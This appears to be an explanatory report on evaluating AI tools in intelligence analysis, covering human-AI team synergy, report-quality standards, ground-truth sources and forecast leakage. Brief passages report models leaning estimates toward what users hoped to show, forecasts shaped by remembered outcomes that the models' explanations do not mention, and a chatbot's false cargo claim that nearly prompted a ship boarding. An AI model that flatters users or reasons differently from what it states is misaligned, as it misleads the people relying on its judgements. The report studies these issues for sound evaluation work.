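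Results differed most by whether the people or the AI did better alone. One experiment shows this using the same design, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy (73%) for different tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, an augmentation of 14 points and a synergy of −4. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so augmentation and synergy were both +9. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to believe the AI, but the experiments did not test this directly.

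Two popular remedies made no significant difference. Teams did no better when the AI explained its answers or when it displayed its confidence.

These averages are poor forecasts for any particular tool. Nearly all the variation in synergy (97.7%) reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance, and Vaccaro and colleagues could explain only some of it. The participants included doctors, students and online workers, and the researchers had picked the tasks. The difference between cases where the human was better alone and cases where the AI was better alone is probably the most durable result, since the medical studies that Campagner and colleagues collected show a similar difference. If the pattern holds, stronger models will make negative synergy more common, even while analysts keep improving with their help.

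### Whether people had a chance to learn

Berger and colleagues think this view is too pessimistic, because the experiments gave people little chance to find out when the AI was reliable. In the 74 studies, all of which they re-examined, a participant typically attended one session, had no practice, worked through 30 cases and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 studies had conditions in which participants saw the correct answer after each case.

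Synergy was −0.17 without such feedback and +0.12 with it. Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them was only tentative. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers. Synergy was then −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it, although the second figure is based on 24 effects and its interval also includes zero. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Perhaps explanations mislead people until they have seen a few go wrong.

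None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. The studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways, and Berger and colleagues say that their result is a correlation. But the effects kept the same direction when they controlled for each study characteristic that the original analysis had considered.

For an intelligence agency, the finding means that a test on analysts' first day with a tool may underestimate the tool, since they might learn its weak spots within a month. But learning needs accurate and timely feedback. Analysts get that on the border question after a few weeks, but not on a judgement about what a country's foreign policy will be in ten years. Those who work mainly on such long-range questions may never do better with the tool than they did on the first day.

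### A team that beat both its members

A more recent experiment did find synergy. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 people in a classroom played a game in which they managed the stock of a single product. In each period they decided how much to order without knowing future demand. They earned money on sales and paid to store unsold stock. Each participant played one round under each of three arrangements, and the researchers randomised which product went with which arrangement.

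In the first arrangement, participants saw the recommendation of a standard ordering formula and then decided. In the second, they saw the recommendation and reasoning of a language model that had used the formula. In the third, the model placed the orders and participants could guide it every four periods.

On a scale of normalised profit, people with the formula scored 0.466, the model without people scored 0.482, and people advised by the model scored 0.534. Synergy, the gain over the better of the two alone, was about 0.05, or 10%. The "human alone" baseline already included the formula, which was the older tool, so the model had to improve on current practice. The formula by itself scored 0.376. When people could only guide the model from time to time, the score was 0.464, so the benefit depended on how they took part.

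Players were useful because they noticed things the model had missed. In one round, some shipments never arrived, and the model sometimes kept counting them as in transit. Many players realised what had happened and ordered more.

An average can suggest synergy even when no analyst using the AI outperforms both the AI and their own unaided work. Suppose one analyst gets 60% right alone, another gets 90%, and the AI gets 80%. The first analyst copies the AI and rises to 80%, while the second ignores it and stays at 90%. Their average is now 85%, compared with 75% for the analysts alone and 80% for the AI, so the formula gives a synergy of +5. But the first analyst only matched the AI, and the second did no better than before. The agency could get the same result by giving the first analyst's questions to the AI.

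Baek and colleagues could not observe the same person playing the same round with and without the AI, but they found a way to calculate the minimum share of people who gained from working with it. Suppose 80% of people would fall below a given score even if each could use the better of their own result and the AI's. If only 20% of the people working with the AI fall below that score, at least 60% must have done better than either option. By this method, at least 30% to 60% of participants in the game gained, depending on the round. The average gain for individuals was clearly positive in one round and indistinguishable from zero in the other two. A classroom game with quick feedback is also a more favorable setting than most intelligence work.

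### Whether to keep the person in the task

If evaluators mostly test AI alone, developers will build AI to work alone. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that this is already happening. In their view, contests between AI systems and people implicitly make replacing people the goal, while scoring human-AI teams instead would lead to AI that complements people and is better for society. They would keep tests of the AI alone as a cheap first screen, use simulated partners for quick improvements, and save real participants for systems close to release. Simulated partners need to be used with care, because simulated patients predicted the behaviour of real ones badly in the trial by Bean and colleagues.

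The opposing view is that where the AI is already better, evaluators should take the person out of the task instead of looking for a good team. The divide in the 106 experiments supports this view, as does a result cited by epocrates, a medical reference service, in a summary of the clinical debate. GPT-4 alone reached a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, while physicians using it reached 76%. According to the summary, clinicians also judge poorly when to trust a model, and regular use may erode the skills they need to supervise it. If that is right, analysts would become less able to supervise the AI as the agency came to depend on their supervision.

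The second camp relies on numbers from Vaccaro and colleagues, who do not share its conclusion. They blame the way the experiments divided the work, and would give the AI only the parts of a task at which it is clearly better. Only three of the experiments set such a division beforehand. Synergy in those was +0.22, but with so few results the true figure could easily be negative.

An AI that is more accurate than analysts across a hundred questions may still be less accurate on the ten where an adversary has planted false reports or the analyst knows something that no file contains. If people can recognise those ten in advance, the agency can give them to analysts and let the AI answer the rest. Otherwise, the accuracy argument for removing the person is strong. Both camps should be able to agree that the agency needs results for the AI alone and for the team on the kinds of questions the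 agency handles.

An agency may reasonably keep the analyst despite a synergy of −3.5 points if the law or the minister requires a person to answer for the judgement. It should recognise the loss of accuracy and look for ways to reduce it.

### What a synergy score leaves out

*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) objects to treating synergy as a yes-or-no test. Because the test compares a team with its own members, it favors teams whose members are weak. An analyst with 40% accuracy and an AI with 45% achieve synergy if they reach 50% together, even though the team is still wrong half the time. If the AI is never wrong, synergy is impossible, even though an analyst who passed on its answers would always be right.

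A team can also do better than the AI overall but worse on the questions that matter most. Suppose that 10 of the 100 border questions involve deliberate deception. The AI alone gets 74 of the 90 ordinary questions and 6 of the 10 deceptive ones right, while the team gets 85 and 3 right. The team's synergy is still 88 − 80 = +8, but it falls for the deception more often than the AI alone.

Ferrario and colleagues would therefore count past synergy as one piece of evidence that a team is reliable. Past synergy carries more weight if the gain is large and persists through software updates and changes in the cases. They would also consider the team's absolute accuracy, its results for different groups of cases and the effort it demands.

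That effort is easy to overlook, because a score of +8 doesn't show how long the team took. If analysts spend half an hour on each question, the first team spends 50 hours per hundred questions to get 8 more right, or about six hours for each extra right answer. Six hours is little time to spend on a judgement that a minister will rely on to evacuate an embassy. But an agency that receives 10,000 images a day would need hundreds of analysts to spend half an hour on each one.

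## Choosing the outcome to measure

Augmentation and synergy are differences between scores, so an evaluator first has to decide what to count. The examples so far have mostly counted right answers. An agency could instead count images found, hours saved or reports that ministers liked, and a tool can improve one while making another worse. Ish and colleagues use a self-driving car to illustrate the problem. Its camera system's *performance* is how often the system recognises a stop sign, while the system's *effectiveness* depends on how often the car stops at one.

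In intelligence work, several steps separate an AI tool's output from its effect on the country's security. An analyst forms a judgement with the tool's help, the agency issues a report, and an official makes a decision that affects security.

| Link | What one can measure | How soon | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's output | Errors in a translation; recall and precision of flags | Hours | Whether the analyst uses the output or notices its errors |
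| Analyst's judgement | Whether the answer or probability proved right | At once for past questions, weeks to years for live ones | Whether the judgement matters to any decision |
| Finished report | Sourcing, treatment of alternatives, clarity of argument | Days | Whether the conclusion is true |
| Decision | Which option officials choose, and whether the report changed their choice | Days in an exercise, months in real life | What the other option would have led to |
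| Effect on security | Whether an attack, a war or a rescue took place | Months to decades | Whether the tool had anything to do with it |

The measures lower in the table are closer to what the agency cares about, but they take longer and are harder to attribute to the tool. Researchers have studied decisions less than report writing. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI for investigations that use public or technical data, found no paper that tested whether decisions made with AI-assisted intelligence were faster, more accurate or better calibrated. Tools can fail even at turning output into a report. In one study in the review, language models could write structured drafts while sorting and searching material, but none produced an acceptable report on who was behind a complex cyberattack.

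### A false report that nearly led to a boarding

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an AI error reached the decision stage and nearly led the United States to intercept a Chinese ship. The public account comes from four unnamed people who spoke to the CNN reporters Lillis and Cohen. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises what they said.

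An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the analyst missed the error and used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. The report then circulated within the military, where its familiar format apparently made it look reliable.

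Commanders began preparing to intercept the ship. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that two of the sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and the other two said aircraft were already in the air. Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and called off the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had not commented when The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) appeared.

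An evaluator following the chatbot that week could have reached very different conclusions depending on which link in the chain they measured. If they knew the true cargo, they would have found an error by checking either the chatbot's output or the analyst's judgement. If they counted reports issued, the total would have gone up by one. If they looked for harm at the end of the chain, they would have found only wasted flying hours, because no one boarded the ship. An agency that counts an error only when it causes harm will therefore overlook near misses. It needs to record corrected reports and cancelled operations too, especially since CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before.

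But a test that stopped at the analyst's judgement would have made the organisation look worse than it was, because someone later in the process caught the error. An agency may therefore want to include its reviewers in the test. It would also want to know how much catching the error depended on luck, which isn't clear from the published accounts.

### Why the effect on security is out of reach

A company can sometimes measure how a better algorithm affects its revenue. Ish and colleagues imagine Netflix doing this by working out how better recommendations affect the number of subscribers who stay. A foreign ministry has no equivalent of revenue, and it rarely learns what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

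Each decision also has many causes. A minister who reads an AI-assisted assessment has probably also talked to the ambassador and read the newspapers. Even if the decision turns out well, it is hard to say how much the assessment contributed, let alone the software used for one paragraph of it.

A warning can also prevent what it predicts. Suppose the analyst puts the chance of the border closing at 70%, the minister threatens sanctions, and the neighbour keeps the border open. The forecast now looks too high, although it may have been right until the minister acted on it. An evaluator can leave such cases out of the scoring, but they may well be the cases where the analysis did the most good.

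Ish and colleagues judge a system by how well it supports the next step in the intelligence process. For software that flags images, the next step is the analyst's review, so the measure is how many useful images she finds in the time she has. For a chatbot that an analyst consults, the next step is her judgement, which an evaluator can measure only by testing the analyst and the chatbot together.

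Ish and colleagues find that the principle lets them reason about the impact of tools that prioritise information or direct collection, but they could derive only minimum standards for automated analysis and evaluation support. A mistranslated sentence may have no effect or may start a war, depending on who reads it and what they do next.

Measuring only the next step can also hide a bottleneck in the step after it. Ish and colleagues cite the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find objects in drone video. Faster processing gives analysts more material, but making sense of it takes skills that come from training and experience. If the agency is short of analysts with those skills, the tool could do very well on the next-step measure without the agency producing any more assessments. The principle also can't show whether the money would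 have been better spent on linguists.

### Citation counts and satisfied readers

Agencies already use stand-ins for the effect on security. Ish and colleagues describe a 2016 paper from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) on how it assessed collection programmes. ODNI looked at how well a programme's reports matched the government's list of priorities, how often finished intelligence cited them, and how intelligence professionals and customers judged the reports' value.

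Ish and colleagues object that these methods measure customer satisfaction, not what the reports achieve. Officials should prefer a programme that makes the country safer to one whose reports are popular and much cited. Ish and colleagues accept that agencies need such proxies, because the reports' real effect is so hard to trace. A citation is a next-step measure, since it shows that an analyst used the report, but a rising count does not prove that security has improved.

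AI makes citations a weaker sign that a report was used. A drafting assistant might cite twenty reports in a paragraph where an analyst would have cited three, raising the count without the reports influencing anyone's judgement. User satisfaction can also be a poor measure. In Allen and Peterson's price experiment, models gave users estimates that leaned towards what the users hoped to show, and people may well be happiest with a tool that misleads them in this way.

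Evaluators can test a proxy on past questions with known answers. Suppose readers rated 50 reports highly and 50 poorly, and 36 of the highly rated reports and 35 of the poorly rated ones proved right. Those ratings would be almost useless as a guide to accuracy. Even a proxy that passes needs to be tested again once analysts start using the tool, because the tool may raise the proxy score without improving accuracy.

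### What Directive 203 asks of a report

American agencies have official criteria for judging the finished report. Intelligence Community Directive 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine "tradecraft" standards for the product itself, which in the 2015 text are:

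1. Describe the quality and credibility of the sources, data and methods.
2. Express and explain the uncertainty of major judgements.
3. Distinguish the underlying intelligence from assumptions and judgements.
4. Analyse alternatives.
5. Show why the analysis matters to the customer, and address its implications.
6. Argue clearly and logically.
7. Explain how judgements have changed since earlier reports, or that they have not.
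8. Make accurate judgements.
9. Use visual information where appropriate.

Under the directive, an analyst who calls an event "likely" must mean a probability of 55% to 80%. Every agency must also regularly review its products against the standards.

Most of the nine standards measure process, and only the eighth is directly about being right. Under it, analysts should make the most accurate judgement possible from the available information, and should not avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong. Van Gelder (2019) explains in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* that reviewers grade the other eight standards from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent), but rate the eighth as "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned". These labels suggest that reviewers grade how plainly the analyst stated a judgement, not whether it came true.

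If a manager adds up the eight numbers, a report can therefore score the maximum of 24 and still be false. It can also get 0 for logic and 3 for everything else, for a total of 21. As a remedy, van Gelder discusses setting a minimum score for the most important standards, so that good charts can't compensate for bad reasoning.

Individual reviewers also agreed poorly with one another when *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) tested the scale. According to van Gelder, who worked in the same research project, agreement became reasonable when the researchers combined the ratings of three people working independently. The raters also felt that the scale encouraged box-ticking. To check whether a report separates assumptions from evidence, a reviewer has to work out what the assumptions are. A tired reviewer may just look for a sentence that mentions some, and a language model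 can supply one in every report.

Whether or not the directive covered the ship report, a reviewer who took the first standard seriously would have asked where the identification of the cargo came from. Tracing it to the manifest could have exposed the chatbot's mistake before any aircraft took off. A reviewer who only checked that the report had a section on sources could have approved it.

### A scorecard for the AI itself

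The Multisource AI Scorecard Table, or MAST, applies the same nine standards to software. A group in a public-private programme sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security devised it in 2019, according to *PADTHAI-MM* (2024), a paper on designing trustworthy AI. In *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021), the reader imagines being an analyst who gets results from an AI system, and rates the system from 0 to 3 on each standard. For instance, a system that gives an answer without its sources would get a low rating on the first standard.

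*Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, 2023) reports a test of the scorecard with 177 subject matter experts. The researchers built two versions of each of two decision-support systems, one designed to earn high ratings and the other low. The experts generally rated the high versions higher, and their ratings correlated strongly with their trust in the systems. But Salehi warns that higher ratings may not mean that the person and the AI perform better together.

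Trust can rise without improving team accuracy, as an example using the earlier formula shows. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time. Analysts who distrust it are right on 85% of the questions it gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong, so the team is right 78% of the time (0.68 + 0.10). After a redesign, the analysts trust the AI more. They keep 95% of its right answers but correct only 10% of its wrong ones, and the team is still right 78% of the time (0.76 + 0.02).

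Better explanations and sourcing could help analysts trust the AI when they should. *PADTHAI-MM* cites a face-matching study in which features inspired by the scorecard contributed to better decisions under some conditions. The scorecard is therefore a reasonable checklist for a buyer or designer, but a high rating does not replace testing the team's judgements.

### Good judgement and good luck

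The best argument for process measures is that outcomes depend partly on luck, as they did for the two house buyers. Helzner (2026), in *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty*, points out that this luck can affect a test's answer key. If the labels come from outcomes, a sound decision that ended badly is marked as a mistake.

Luck matters most when there are few cases. Suppose a careful analyst is right on 80% of questions and a careless one on 60%, and their errors are independent. If both answer a single question, the careful analyst does better only 32% of the time, the careless one does better 12% of the time, and they tie otherwise. If both answer 100 questions, the careless analyst will come out ahead less than once in a thousand tests. Outcome measures therefore work well for judging a tool over many reports, but poorly for judging a single report.

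But a process measure is useful only if the process it rewards leads to better judgements. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that the norms of good tradecraft came from prominent insiders and are only loosely grounded in the science of judgement. They suggest that some recommended practices could even make analysis worse. That is a hypothesis, and the directive's demands for clear sourcing and explicit uncertainty seem sensible in any case. Still, an analyst who describes four sources impeccably can reach a false conclusion if all four are repeating one planted story.

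Decisions should be measured separately from judgements, because a more accurate judgement may not change what anybody does. Suppose evacuating the diplomats costs 2 million, and leaving them there costs 10 million if the border closes and nothing if it stays open. On cost alone, the minister should evacuate them whenever the chance of closure is above 20%. A tool that raises the analyst's estimate from 70% to 85% does not change the decision, but one that raises it from 15% to 30% does. If the minister evacuates at 70% and the border stays open, she still made the right choice, even though spending the 2 million turned out to be unnecessary.

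Evaluators can test this link in an exercise, without waiting for events. Helzner suggests checking whether choices respond to probabilities and consequences in the way a stated standard requires. An evaluator could give some officials a report with a 15% estimate and others the same report with a 30% estimate, and see whether their choices differ. This would show whether officials use the estimate sensibly, though not whether the estimate is right.

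### Settling the outcomes in advance

A workable rule is to choose as the primary outcome the furthest link along the chain that the evaluator can compare with and without the tool, score against a firmer standard than opinion, and observe before the agency has to decide whether to adopt the tool.

For a chatbot that helps with questions like the border closure, the outcome to measure will usually be the accuracy of the analyst's final judgement, tested on questions with known answers. If analysts give probabilities, evaluators can score them with a measure such as the Brier score. For software that flags images, the outcome is the number of useful images found in a normal working day. For a translation that goes straight to its reader, it is whether the reader gets the facts right.

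Some questions will not have answers in time. For these, the evaluator has to measure the quality of the report instead, using at least three independent raters, and should present the result as a finding about process.

Time and cost are secondary outcomes. The time should include checking and correcting the AI's work, and the cost should include training and review as well as the licence. The acceptable amounts depend on the work. Ish and colleagues point out that analysts of long-term strategy may have more time to check a tool's output than those supporting an operation, and may therefore tolerate more false alarms.

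Evaluators should count severe errors separately from other errors. Ish and colleagues can measure the harm of a false alarm in lost analyst time, but they see no defensible way to quantify the harm of a missed item. If an evaluator averages the two together, hundreds of minutes saved could hide one missed missile launcher. It helps to define a severe error clearly, for example as "a false statement that would justify using force if somebody believed it". Such errors are rare, so a small test can't rule them out. If a tool makes none in 100 independent cases, its true rate could still be about 3%.

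The evaluator should write all this down before collecting any data. If someone runs five independent tests of a useless tool, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, there is a 23% chance that at least one will show a benefit. Ish and colleagues would choose the measures before anyone even builds the system, because engineers tune it to whatever the agency measures.

The plan should also state what result would be good enough. An agency might require at least five more right answers per hundred questions, no more than ten extra minutes per question, and no increase in severe errors. If the team gets eight more answers right but makes four severe errors instead of one, the tool has failed the test, even if it saved time.

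## Finding cases whose right answers are known

To count right answers or severe errors, an evaluator needs a reference answer (the answer counted as correct) for every case. The choice of reference answer can determine the result. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* contrasts two tests in cyber intelligence. GPT-4o beat human experts on a test of structured knowledge, but no model was good enough when analysts graded the models' work on criteria such as factual accuracy, attribution and operational usefulness.

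There are five main sources of reference answers:

| Source | How to build it | What it suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live forecasting questions | Ask about coming events, record the answers and wait | Predictions for the next weeks or months | It is slow, and vague wording leaves outcomes in dispute |
| Historical cases | Collect what analysts had at the time and hide the ending | Long-range questions, quick tests | The AI or the analyst may know the ending |
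| Invented scenarios | Choose the truth, then write reports that fit it | Deception, rare events, leading questions | The clues may be tidier than in real files |
| Expert answers | Ask specialists to agree on an answer | Questions that no event will settle | The experts may share a mistake |
| Blind grading | Have people score reports without knowing who or what wrote them | Sourcing, reasoning, clarity | Graders differ, and may reward polish |

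### Waiting for events

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call live questions the gold standard. The outcome hasn't happened yet, so no model can have read about it.

Questions have to be worded precisely enough for their answers to be marked, as in "Will the neighbour close every road crossing for at least 24 hours before 1 March?" rather than "Will tensions at the border rise?" Analysts' ordinary prose is often closer to the vaguer question. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) cites a Canadian study in which only 80% of forecasts were clear enough to score, and a 2016 review of American naval intelligence that rated 45% of judgements "unclear".

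Questions can also depend on one another. If the answers to fifty of them depend on whether one government falls, a forecaster who guesses that event correctly will look highly skilled. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend testing over several separate periods.

An evaluator can also score reports that analysts have already published. In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) had several readers turn each verbal forecast into a probability. For example, five readers took "not likely" in a 2007 estimate on Iraq to mean a 70% to 85% chance that the event would not happen. Subject experts who had not seen the forecasts then judged what had happened. The experts could judge 144 forecasts across ten products. Of the 34 that readers put at about 80%, 28 came true.

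### Hindsight

Historical cases provide answers immediately, but people who know the outcome find it hard to judge what was foreseeable. In research by Philip Tetlock, cited by Lehner and colleagues, political analysts even remembered their own stated probabilities as 10 to 15 points closer to what happened than they had been. Analysts should therefore write down their probabilities when they make a forecast.

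Hindsight can also affect the case file. Somebody who knows that the border closed will tend to include the one cable that mentioned it and leave out two hundred that led nowhere. A fairer file contains everything that reached the desk in a fortnight. Graders shouldn't know the outcome, or they may mistake a lucky report for a well-reasoned one.

### When the AI has read the ending

If a language model was trained on text up to 2026, that text probably includes how a crisis in 2023 ended. The model's "forecast" of that crisis is then partly recall, which inflates its score and also the team's, because the analyst receives the recalled answer as advice. Both scores therefore overstate how well the model and the team would forecast a crisis that hasn't ended yet.

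Telling a model to ignore answers it may have seen in training only partly works. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 forecasting questions, with instructions to use only knowledge from before January 2023. The instructions removed 48% of the models' advantage on questions whose answers they could have read in training, and only 33% in politics and geopolitics.

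About 98% of the models' written explanations did not mention later events, yet the forecasts still benefited from knowledge of those events. This is a problem for the approach in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), which splits a model's explanation into separate claims and dates each one. The approach can catch a leak that appears in the explanation, but not one that only changes the probability the model gives.

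Even a faint memory of an event can distort a model's score. Suppose a model with no memory of an event would give it a 40% chance, and the event happened. The squared error is 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.09. In general, moving a forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the truth reduces its squared error by a fraction *w* × (2 − *w*).

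Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, derived this rule and tested it by planting leaks. They trained two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. One document that gave the outcome improved the Brier score (the average squared error, where lower is better) by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain was 13 times larger on the hardest fifth of questions than on the easiest. A test made up of famous surprises, which evaluators of warning analysis may well want, is therefore especially vulnerable to leaks.

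### How to test for remembered answers

The usual test for memorised answers compares a model's scores before and after its training cut-off, the date its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie show that this is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after their cut-offs, so none could have memorised the answers. Four still did clearly better on the earlier of these questions. A model's knowledge gets stale, so its scores can fall over time even if it has memorised nothing. Equal scores before and after the cut-off don't rule out memorisation either.

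One better test is to check for a sudden jump in error at the cut-off, because knowledge should go stale gradually while memorised outcomes stop abruptly. Another is to compare the model with a second one that cannot have memorised any of the answers but whose knowledge goes stale at a similar rate. Suppose the first model's Brier score worsens from 0.12 before its cut-off to 0.20 after it, while the second model's worsens from 0.19 to 0.22 on the same questions. Memory then accounts for about 0.05 of the first model's 0.08 change (0.08 − 0.03), and its corrected score on the older questions is 0.17.

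Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5 with older models from the same family and found a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cut-off. When they used other controls, they found no significant leakage in any of the leading models, but those comparisons could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11.

An AI that can search the web may also find the answer there. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched Google on 393 questions and limited the results to pages dated before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page still contained major information from after that date, and for 41% a page gave the answer outright. In one case, a 2016 article had a sidebar about a North Korean missile launch in December 2023. On 93 questions with such leaks, a model's Brier score was 0.24 with clean pages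 and 0.11 with the most revealing ones. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching a frozen, dated copy of the web instead.

Sometimes a question's inclusion in a test reveals its answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine a 2025 test that reuses a question from 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known by 2025 only if she had died. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another had this flaw. Evaluators can avoid it by using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the test date.

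Questions about the future avoid all these leaks. If the agency can't wait for the outcomes, it can use events that happened after the model was trained, but it should count from the release date because stated training cut-offs are unreliable. Unpublished cases also work if their outcomes are secret too. A classified file on a coup isn't suitable if the coup was front-page news, because the model may have been trained on the news reports.

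Evaluators can also alter a case by changing its names, places and ending. If the altered reports point to an open border but the AI still predicts the closure that actually happened, it is probably remembering the real case.

### Inventing the truth

It is often impossible to tell from real data who is right. Allen and Peterson cite a study in which 29 teams of researchers analysed the same dataset. Their estimates ranged from a slight fall in the odds of an event to almost a tripling, and nobody could tell which teams were wrong because the true effect was unknown. Allen and Peterson invented their hospital prices to avoid this problem.

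An evaluator can do the same with the border by first deciding that the neighbour will close it, then writing the reports that would follow, including a false cable planted by the neighbour. She can give one group the file with the false cable and another group the file without it, then compare their answers to measure how much the cable misleads the first group.

Invented cases are often too neat. The intelligence problems that Marcoci and colleagues used contained everything needed to solve them, which real files seldom do. Writers may also leave accidental clues. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in one dataset generated from news articles. Evaluators can check for such clues by asking a few people to guess the answers without the file, since anyone who does much better than chance is probably using them.

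### When experts are wrong together

For some questions, the best available answer is the one specialists agree on. An experiment in German military intelligence relied on expert answers. But specialists can share bad habits. Lehner and colleagues cite research in which experienced police investigators were confident that they could spot lies, yet did no better than untrained students. If an evaluation treated those investigators' judgments as the right answers, it would score an AI that copied their mistakes as correct.

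Suppose an AI is scored against a panel's answers, and the panel is wrong on 10 of 100 cases. An AI that is right on all 100 would score 90%, while one that made the same 10 mistakes as the panel and no others would score 100%. Comparisons between people and AI are also distorted, because analysts who trained at the same agency as the panel probably share more of its errors than the AI does, which raises their score relative to the AI's.

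Outside experts reduce this risk, especially if they answer separately before conferring and never see the AI's output. They reduce it further if they have evidence that the test's participants lack, such as information from a source who came forward a year later. The evaluator should record split votes. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of medical recommendations, calls for documenting who chose the labels, how they produced them and which labels are at high risk of bias.

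### How far graders agree

According to Riehle, two graders separately score each finished report that ODNI reviews and then agree on a result, which a third grader checks. The graders normally don't score accuracy because it is so hard to establish. An evaluator who uses this procedure should keep the separate scores, because the agreed score doesn't show how far apart the graders were.

Marcoci and colleagues tested how consistently fifteen people with or studying for research degrees graded 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, after two hours of training. The intra-class correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the reports rather than the graders, was 0.37 for a single grader, 0.61 for the average of three and 0.90 for the average of all fifteen. Dropping the criterion on visual information raised the figure for three graders to 0.76, almost as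 much as doubling the number of graders. High agreement doesn't prove that the graders are right, since they might all be impressed by the same fluent prose.

AI graders are cheaper and do well on simple tasks. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 models on 534 items, with questions such as whether a text was harmful. The best models agreed closely with the human labels, although one person had written all the labels.

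Interpretation is harder to grade. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), a model graded one-sentence interpretations of what teachers had said in interviews. Its scores showed the same broad differences between models as human graders' scores, but they differed substantially in size, and the grading model often misjudged nuanced or non-literal interpretations. Han and colleagues would use AI graders to weed out poor models, not to replace human judgement.

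The grader in that study was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now old, and current models may do better. An agency can check a model's grading by having people grade a random sample of the same reports and publishing how often they agree with the model. It should also avoid using one model as both assistant and grader, because the model might mark its own mistakes as correct.

### Answers that the decision hides

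In some cases, evaluators never learn the right answer. The Defense Post describes a tip that terrorists plan to attack a concert. The authorities add security, and no attack takes place. The tip may have been false, or the attackers may have noticed the guards and given up. If officials had dismissed the tip, nobody would have investigated it, and they might never have learned of a plot that failed for other reasons.

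The problem of *selective labels* arises when the truth is observable only for some cases and the decision itself affects which ones. D'Amour encountered it while advising a lender, as described in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025). The lender's records showed whether approved borrowers had repaid, but not whether rejected applicants would have. He could therefore check the AI where it was stricter than the loan officers, but not where it was more lenient.

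Suppose officers follow up 300 of 1,000 leads and find 60 real threats. An AI would have chosen 400 leads. The officers followed up 250 of these and found 55 threats, but they dismissed the other 150, so the AI would have found between 55 and 205 threats. An evaluator who counted only the known threats would conclude that the AI was slightly worse than the officers.

Filling the gap with results from similar leads is risky. As *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out, the decision-maker may have noticed something that isn't in the records. For example, an officer might have dismissed a lead because the caller sounded drunk.

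It is safer to investigate some dismissed leads at random. If the agency checked 50 of the 150 and 5 were real, the likely range for the AI's total would narrow to about 60 to 90. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) instead uses differences in the rules people apply. The leads a lenient officer follows up give some idea of what a strict colleague would have missed.

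Neither method helps with warnings that may have prevented what they predicted, like the border forecast that led the minister to threaten sanctions. Lehner and colleagues suggest having independent judges sort forecasts into those that clearly affected events, those that possibly did and those that clearly did not, then comparing accuracy across the groups. They saw no sign of such an effect in their ten products, but eight of those came from commercial publishers, whose forecasts governments may be less likely to act on.

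### Choosing the mix of cases

Sampling from past reports leaves out events that no report covered. In 1951, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its assessments and judged 25 correct, 3 incorrect and 8 still open. But as Riehle notes, the committee had completely missed the Berlin blockade and North Korea's attack on the South. An evaluator therefore needs a list of important events as well as a list of reports.

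News archives have the opposite bias, because they mostly record things that happened. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of one news-based dataset consists of questions too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, such as whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. A test also needs cases where something could have happened but didn't, such as a coup that failed or a border that stayed open.

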